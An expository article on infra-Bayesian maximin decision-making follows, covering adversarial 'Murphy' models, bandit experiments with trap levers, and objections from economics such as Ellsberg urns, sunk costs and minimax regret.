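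- If Murphy can pick again on Tuesday after hearing the guess, the value is 0, whatever he knows about Monday.

The differences in the first three cases arise only because the agent can't see Tuesday's ball before guessing. If it could, it would always win. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (2024) bases a general framework on two such assumptions. Stickiness determines when Murphy has to fix his choices, and the order of play determines whether he sees the agent's latest action first. The paper proves that different assumptions can lead to different optimal values, so a designer has to specify when Murphy chooses, what he sees and what he remembers.

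In Latha and colleagues' version, Murphy sees the agent's action, chooses again at every step and receives his own observations. He can also specify a separate distribution for each possible state, so not knowing the current state doesn't put him at a disadvantage, though not knowing the past can, as with Monday's cup.

Hidden states also make the game much harder to solve. Latha and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of steps, deciding whether the agent can guarantee a given expected reward is PSPACE-hard, which probably makes it harder than the NP-complete problems mentioned earlier. For the long-run average reward, no algorithm can decide this question in every case. With discounting, an algorithm can approximate the value as closely as we like, but none can always tell whether the value is above a given threshold.

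## Testing an agent and judging whether its guarantee is worth having

The theorems describe what an agent can guarantee, but a designer also needs to know whether a program built this way beats simpler ones. Aryal and colleagues wrote the first such program in 2026, for problems with no states and finitely many outcomes. It keeps a list of candidate policies, some of them random. In each round it computes each candidate's worst-case expected reward, draws an action from the policy with the highest value, and updates its belief.

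### Three bandit tests

The first test used only complete hypotheses, which leave Murphy nothing to choose. The maximin agent and a Bayesian agent started with the same hypotheses and the same uniform prior. With matched random seeds, they made the same choices and had exactly the same regret in all four environments. This checks the code, because a mistake in the update or the rescaling would have made their results differ.

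The second test used the two levers from earlier, whose odds lie between 0.3 and 0.7 for lever 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for lever 2. The maximin agent always pulls lever 2, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Aryal and colleagues compared it with Bayesian agents that were each certain that the odds of each lever were at a particular end of its range. A Bayesian agent certain that the odds are 0.7 for lever 1 and 0.4 for lever 2 pulls lever 1 forever. If the odds are really 0.3 and 0.8, it averages 0.5 less per round than it would by pulling lever 2. The maximin agent averages at most 0.3 less per round than it would with the better lever, and this happens when the odds are 0.7 and 0.4.

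But an agent that is certain of one pair of odds can't learn, so it is a weak baseline. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the permitted range expects 0.5 from lever 1 and 0.6 from lever 2, so it also pulls lever 2 and does as well as the maximin agent. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that the intervals alone don't determine which prior a Bayesian should use, whereas the maximin agent can use the intervals directly.

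The third test used a trap. Its two levers give a reward with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, but in risky worlds the better one sometimes gives −1,000. The losses Aryal and colleagues report fit a 1% chance of the −1,000 on each pull and runs of 100 pulls. With those numbers, choosing the trapped lever over the other loses 9.6 per pull in expectation, and avoiding the better lever in a safe world loses 0.4 per pull.

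The table gives regret relative to an agent that knows everything about the world. Some of the Bayesian agents use Thompson sampling, and the others are greedy, meaning they always take the action that looks best.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | 95th percentile | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Maximin | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 9.6 | 144 | 4% |
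| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 609.6 | 960 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 99% risky | 28.8 | 124.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% risky | 595.2 | 950.4 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Maximin | 39.6 | 40 | 0% |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 0.4 | 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling, prior 1% risky | 1.6 | 6.8 | 1.5% |

The Bayesian with the wrong prior does badly because it keeps pulling the better lever until it receives a reward of −1,000. That reward is impossible in a safe world, so the agent then assigns probability 1 to the world being risky and stops pulling that lever. The chance of at least one such reward in 100 pulls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%, close to the catastrophe rate in the table.

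The large gap in the table appears because the test used a Bayesian with a prior of 1% on risky worlds. A Bayesian that gives risky worlds a probability of α expects 0.7 − 10α from the better lever and 0.3 from the other, so it avoids the better lever whenever α is above 4%. A Bayesian that knew nothing about the type of world and gave each type a probability of 50% would be about as cautious as the maximin agent.

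The last three rows make the Bayesian look slightly better than it is. Only 1% of the worlds in those rows are risky, so its losses in the risky ones hardly affect the median or the 95th percentile. A loss of about 610 in 1% of the runs adds roughly 6 to the Bayesian's average regret, which is still far below the maximin agent's.

### What the tests support

The paper's title claims that infra-Bayesian agents outperform classical reinforcement learning "for worst-case robustness". The results support the narrower claim that both the maximin agent and a Bayesian with a reasonable prior avoid the damage a bad prior can do.

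None of the three tests covers the case that motivated incomplete hypotheses, where the true environment is missing from the learner's list. In the trap test, even the Bayesian with the wrong prior gave the true type of world a probability of 1%, which is enough for it to learn the truth eventually. In a risky world, this Bayesian pulls the trapped lever 100 times on average before the first −1,000, so its expected regret levels off at about 960. In a safe world, the maximin agent loses 0.4 on every pull, so its regret passes 960 after 2,400 pulls.

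Aryal and colleagues admit that their regret bounds remain linear, meaning that regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They measure regret against the best policy for the true environment. By the weaker standard of maximin regret, the agent in the second test has nothing to learn, because it earns at least 0.4 in expectation from the first round. Linear regret against the stricter benchmark is therefore compatible with the theory. For the same reason, the tests provide little evidence about learning an incomplete hypothesis, which is the main subject of the theorems. The paper's experiment on Newcomb's problem doesn't test such learning either, since the agent knew the game in advance.

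In the trap test, the agent fails to learn because its belief is a union of the two types of world. A union lets Murphy choose the type, so no weight on "safe" can build up. If the designer had listed "safe" and "risky" as two hypotheses with prior weights, a sufficiently patient agent would have tested the better lever.

### Remote disasters

A common objection to worst-case choice is that the worst case is usually absurd. A person could have a stroke in the next few seconds, but people don't normally plan around that possibility. An agent that always prepared for the worst conceivable outcome would apparently do nothing else.

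Kosoy replies that the agent applies maximin within each hypothesis and uses a prior to weigh the hypotheses against one another, so it doesn't consider the worst conceivable outcome. For example, a hypothesis can limit the chance of a stroke in the next hour to at most one in a million. Murphy will then set the chance to one in a million, which barely changes the value of any plan. The agent assumes the worst only where its hypotheses set no limit.

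The hardest cases are hypotheses that do permit a disaster. Suppose an agent is about to play a bandit game, and a meteor might hit the building. The agent assigns 95% probability to the hypothesis that the game will proceed normally and 5% to a hypothesis under which anything can happen, including the meteor. If the agent dies under the second hypothesis whatever it does, that hypothesis does not affect its choice, as with the earlier mixtures.

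But some actions may be worth something even if the meteor comes, such as saying goodbye to one's family. Suppose the agent has three options with the following guaranteed rewards.

| | Normal game | Meteor hypothesis | Mixture with 5% on the meteor | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play at once | 0.90 | 0 | 0.855 | 0 |
| Call the family, then play | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.861 | 0.30 |
| Spend the day on goodbyes | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.405 | 0.40 |

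With the mixture, the agent makes a short call and then plays. The call is worthwhile if the meteor hypothesis has a weight above 3.2%, because it lowers the payoff in the normal game by only 0.01. Spending the whole day on goodbyes would require a weight above 71%. With the union, the agent spends the whole day on goodbyes. So the objection holds for an agent that puts all its uncertainty into one credal set, but not for an agent with a prior.

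The reply also depends on bounded rewards. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, a hypothesis with weight w can change the comparison between two plans by at most w, so a meteor hypothesis with weight 0.001 can't reverse a preference of 0.01. But if the designer gives a catastrophe a reward of −1,000, the same hypothesis can shift the comparison by about 1. Bayesian agents have the same problem with small probabilities of enormous losses, and maximin doesn't solve it.

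A related worry is that an agent that understands all of physics except one particle might treat data from an experiment on that particle as a hostile program and blow up the laboratory to stop it. Kosoy again answers that the agent's prior can include hypotheses under which the particle behaves randomly or harmlessly, so the agent doesn't begin by leaving everything to Murphy. It gives up such a hypothesis only if the data count against it. Likewise, the agent can treat pseudorandom numbers as fair coin tosses if that is among its hypotheses.

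This answer moves much of the difficulty into the prior. The designer no longer has to assign probabilities to everything Murphy controls, but still has to choose a weight for each hypothesis.

### When the world isn't hostile

Some critics accept the prior and still find Murphy too hostile. Things a person doesn't understand usually add noise to the results of an action, and the noise can help as well as hurt. On this view, Murphy must be constrained by laws that the agent hasn't discovered and may never discover.

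For example, a pupil who guesses at random on a multiple-choice test with five options per question gets about 20%. Scoring far below that on a long test would require something working against the pupil. If a hypothesis lets Murphy write the answer key after seeing the answers, the maximin value is 0. If it requires the key to be fixed in advance, independently of the pupil's random guesses, the value is 20%.

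Most environments are less harmful to an agent than Murphy would be, as critics say. The remedy is to make the hypothesis more specific, for example by including the independence of the answer key, rather than to assume a milder opponent under the same hypothesis. When no such regularity is known, the guarantee still holds in a benign world, but an agent that maximises it may miss much better options.

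Experiments with games show how large this loss can be. Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian's *Paranoia versus Overconfidence in Imperfect-Information Games* compares two assumptions a game-playing program can make about its opponent. The "paranoid" program assumes that the opponent will always make the move that is worst for the program. The "overconfident" program assumes that the opponent moves at random. The overconfident program did better in all four kinds of hidden-information games tested, which included kriegspiel, a form of chess in which players can't see the opponent's moves, and a version of the board game kalah. Its advantage grew when players had less information.

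Assuming the worst has worked well for decades in ordinary chess and checkers, but kriegspiel differs in what the opponent can know. As Parker and colleagues explain, the paranoid assumption amounts to an opponent who knows in advance which pure strategy the program will use and can find the best reply to it. A real kriegspiel player doesn't know this, so the paranoid program optimises against moves that its opponent can't reliably find, and its estimate of a position can even be below the true minimax value. The result is evidence against giving Murphy too much information, but it doesn't show how a program with a more accurate hypothesis would have done.

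### The axioms behind maximin

Even if the hypothesis is right, why should an agent look at the lowest expected reward and not, say, the average of the lowest and the highest? One answer comes from economics. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a person's preferences among bets and ask which conditions make that person behave like a maximin agent. They use six axioms:

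1. **Weak order.** The person can compare any two bets, and the comparisons are transitive.
2. **Certainty-independence.** If the person prefers f to g, mixing both with the same constant payoff doesn't change the preference.
3. **Continuity.** If f is better than g and g is better than h, some mixture of f and h is better than g, and another is worse.
4. **Monotonicity.** If f is at least as good as g whatever happens, the person doesn't prefer g.
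5. **Uncertainty aversion.** If f and g are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.
6. **Non-degeneracy.** The person isn't indifferent between all bets.

Their theorem states that preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed convex set C of distributions such that the person ranks each bet f by

min_{P ∈ C} E_P[u(f)].

The sixth axiom makes the set C unique.

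Ellsberg's second urn shows how the axioms differ from the usual ones. With a share of red balls between 0.4 and 0.6, bets C and D are each worth $40. The standard independence axiom applies to mixtures with any bet, so if we mix both C and D with D in equal parts, the half-and-half combination of C and D must be worth the same as D. But that combination pays $50 for certain. Certainty-independence allows this difference because it covers only mixtures with a constant, and D isn't one. Mixing each bet equally with a sure $20 makes both worth $30, so they stay tied, as the axiom requires. The $50 combination also satisfies uncertainty aversion, because it is worth more than either bet alone.

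The theorem shows that maximin is a coherent way to choose, but it doesn't determine which set C an agent should use. In the main interpretation, C is part of a description of a person's preferences, and two people with the same information can have different sets. Gilboa and Schmeidler also mention a second interpretation, in which C contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem and their axioms support Wald's rule. This is closer to Kosoy's use of credal sets, where a set is a claim about the environment that can be true or false. She argues for maximin from what a learner can guarantee, not from axioms. An agent that assumed the best case would have no such guarantee. In the second bandit test, it would count on 0.8 from lever 2 and might get 0.4.

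### The sunk-cost objection

The axioms concern a single choice. In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that problems arise when a person has to choose more than once. They treat a choice as irrational if the person would regret it after analyzing the decision without any new information. They argue that, by this test, people who choose as Ellsberg's subjects do should give up those choices once they see their consequences.

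Their main example, with the colours changed to match the earlier three-colour urn, involves a sunk cost. Before the draw, the agent can pay a price S to receive 10 instead of 0 if the ball is yellow. If the ball isn't yellow, the agent learns this and bets on red or black, receiving 10 if the bet is right. The four plans have the following guaranteed values.

| | Bet on red | Bet on black |
|---|---|---|
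| Pay S | 3.33 − S | 6.67 − S |
| Don't pay | 3.33 | 0 |

If S is 3, the best plan is to pay and bet on black, which guarantees 3.67. If S is 3.5, the best plan is not to pay and to bet on red. If the agent then hears "not yellow", it bets on black in the first case and on red in the second, even though the urn, the information and the remaining bets are the same and only the money already spent differs. Economics students learn that letting past spending affect a choice is a mistake.

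The example also applies to infra-Bayesianism, because its offset update is designed to keep the agent on its original plan. The agent's bet changes because it already has the payoff for yellow, not because it spent money. It would also bet on black if the yellow payoff had been a gift, because black and yellow together make up a known two thirds of the urn. If the agent had paid 3 and then bet on red, its whole course of action would guarantee 0.33 instead of 3.67.

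Al-Najjar and Weinstein give further examples against agents that update each distribution separately. Such an agent may pay a small fee to enter a game, reverse its plan after learning that the ball is not yellow, and end up with less than another available plan would have given it, whatever the ball's colour. The offset update prevents this reversal.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that anyone who models such choices faces a trade-off between three properties:

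- The theory can represent every attitude to unknown odds.
- Each choice depends only on what can still happen.
- The agent carries out the plan it rated best at the start.

A theory can have any two of these in full, but not all three. Epstein and Schneider restrict the sets of priors, which gives up part of the first. Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesian update gives up the second, and Siniscalchi gives up the third. His agent foresees its own reversals and plans around them, sometimes by refusing free information. He thinks finding one of these sacrifices embarrassing is a matter of taste, but he shares some of Al-Najjar and Weinstein's misgivings about giving up the second property, as the infra-Bayesian update does.

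Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that Ellsberg's subjects were applying a habit from everyday life, where a person who offers a bet on unknown odds may be able to manipulate them. Nobody manipulates the laboratory urn. If this explanation is right, caution is rational against an opponent who can influence the odds and a mistake otherwise. As a rule of thumb, a designer could let Murphy choose what traders and predictors do, but not what is drawn from an urn. The rule doesn't cover Kosoy's other reason for incomplete hypotheses, which is that some processes are too complex for the agent to compute even if nobody controls them.

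### Caution that depends on how well the models fit

Another proposal makes caution temporary. In *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, Lanzani (2025) studies an agent that has a prior over complete models but worries that all of them may be wrong. The agent worries less when the models explain the data better.

In his simplest example, the agent can bet on heads, bet on tails or stay out of each coin flip. A correct bet earns 1, a wrong one loses 1, and staying out earns 0. The agent considers two models, in which the probability of heads is 0.9 or 0.4. The true probability is 0.6. The 0.4 model fits the data better, so a Bayesian becomes sure of it and bets on tails, for an average of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 per flip. An agent that always applied maximin to the two models would stay out. But it would also stay out if the 0.4 model were exactly right, and miss an average gain of 0.2 per flip.

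Lanzani's agent values an action a by

Σ_q μ(q) · min_p [E_p[u(a, y)] + R(p‖q)/λ],

where μ(q) is the current weight of model q, y is the outcome, and R(p‖q) is the relative entropy, a measure of how far the distribution p is from the model. Murphy may move away from each model, but he pays for the distance. If λ is close to 0, distance is so expensive that the agent behaves like a Bayesian. As λ grows, it approaches worst-case choice. After t rounds, the agent sets λ to L/(ct), where L measures how much better the best unrestricted model fits the data than the agent's own best model, and c is a constant.

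If the true probability is 0.6, L/t approaches 0.081. With c = 0.1, λ then approaches 0.81 and a bet on tails has a value of −0.19, so the agent doesn't bet. If the true probability is 0.4, λ goes to 0 and the agent bets on tails and gets 0.2 on average.

Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c and up to any chosen margin of error, the agent's long-run average payoff is at least what it could guarantee against every possible outcome, and that the agent does nearly as well as the best action when one of its models is nearly right. However, c depends on the problem, and the proof requires the same model to fit best whatever the agent does, which excludes many bandit problems.

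Kosoy's learner can have both properties in the coin example in another way. The designer lists the two complete models and a third hypothesis that lets Murphy choose every toss. The third hypothesis is always true, and its value is 0 because the agent can stay out. A learner with low maximin regret on all three therefore averages at least about 0 for any coin, and at least about 0.2 if the probability of heads is 0.4. This means that much of the criticism of constant caution applies to an agent with a single vague hypothesis, and much less to one that also has more specific ones.

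### Minimax regret and other targets

The best-known rival to maximin is Savage's minimax regret rule, which minimises the largest shortfall against the best alternative. Suppose an investor has a safe option and a risky one, and Murphy chooses the market conditions.

| | Bad market | Good market | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bold | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

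A maximin agent picks the safe option, which saves 0.05 in a bad market but gives up 0.5 in a good one. A minimax-regret agent picks the bold option, which most people would probably prefer.

But the ranking under minimax regret can depend on options that nobody takes. Adding a third option that pays 1 in a bad market and 0 in a good one raises the bold option's largest regret to 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, while the safe option's stays at 0.5. The investor rejects the third option, which has a regret of 1, but now chooses the safe option instead of the bold one. Under maximin, adding an option never changes the order of the others.

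Kosoy points out that minimax regret is a special case of maximin if the hypotheses may depend on the reward function. To get it, each distribution μ is given an offset, as in the earlier section on updating, of 1 − V(μ), where V(μ) is the best expected reward available under μ. In the original table, the offset is 0.5 in a bad market and 0 in a good one. With the offsets added, the safe option is worth 1 in a bad market and 0.5 in a good one, while the bold option is worth 0.95 and 1. Maximin now picks the bold option, because its worst case is 0.95 and the safe option's is 0.5. That 0.95 equals 1 minus the bold option's largest regret.

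Kosoy generalises this to any performance target of the form

E_{π,μ}[U] ≥ f(μ) in the limit of a patient agent,

where π is the agent's policy, μ the true environment and U the agent's total reward. An ordinary incomplete hypothesis sets f(μ) to its maximin value if μ is consistent with it and demands nothing otherwise. To require that the agent do at least as well as some fixed policy, the designer sets f(μ) to that policy's expected reward. If Murphy also guesses the policy, f can depend on π as well. The target can then say that no change of a certain kind would improve the agent's policy. Kosoy also reports an unpublished theorem under which, given mild assumptions, almost any guarantee a designer might want can take this form.

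Offsets also allow milder forms of caution. With a plain credal set and a reward that is linear in money, an agent that receives a single offer to bet at even odds can always do best by staking either everything or nothing. Suppose instead that its belief consists of two pairs, one in which the bet wins with probability 0.4 and the offset is 0.3, and another in which it wins with probability 0.7 and the offset is 0. A stake of x is then worth the lower of 0.3 − 0.2x and 0.4x, which is highest at x = 0.5, so an agent that can stake up to 1 stakes half.

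Kosoy concedes that this generality is also a weakness, because a framework that can express almost every target does little to determine how an agent should behave. By this argument, a designer loses little by working with maximin, but the agent's behavior still depends mostly on the choice of hypotheses. Kosoy regards the framework as a starting point for finding out which classes of hypotheses an agent can learn, and how much data and computation it needs.

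### Four checks

Anyone who has to judge an agent of this kind can start with four questions.

1. **Is the value above the floor?** The floor is what the agent could guarantee if Murphy were free to do anything. In the second bandit test the floor is 0 and the value is 0.4, so the hypothesis helps. If the two are equal, the guarantee adds nothing to complete ignorance.

2. **Is the hypothesis true?** The designer should test its regularities directly, including those that haven't yet affected the reward. Suppose lever 2 pays 350 times in 1,000 pulls, although its odds should never be below 0.4. By a standard inequality for sums of bounded random quantities, the probability of so few payments is at most 0.7%, however Murphy picks the odds within the hypothesis. A result of 450 would be compatible with the hypothesis, but it wouldn't rule out a probability that sometimes drops to 0.2.

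3. **Does a simple prior do as well?** In the second bandit test, a uniform prior leads to the same choice as maximin. In the trap test, so does any prior that gives risky worlds more than about 4%. If all the priors that a reasonable person might choose recommend the same action, the designer can use an ordinary Bayesian agent. Maximin is more useful if the choice changes from one reasonable prior to another, or if something in the environment can exploit any fixed prior, like the rival who controls the odd bits.

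4. **What does caution cost if the world is benign?** In the trap test, the maximin agent's median regret is 39.2 higher than that of the Bayesian with the 1% prior if nearly all worlds are safe, and 600 lower if nearly all are risky. Taking these medians as rough averages, caution pays if more than about 6% of worlds are risky. The answer also depends on the length of the run. Over 10,000 pulls, caution would cost about 4,000 in a safe world and save about 950 in a risky one, so it would pay only if about 80% of worlds were risky. This calculation treats −1,000 as a loss from which the agent can recover. If the first catastrophe ended the run, the Bayesian would have no chance to learn from it.
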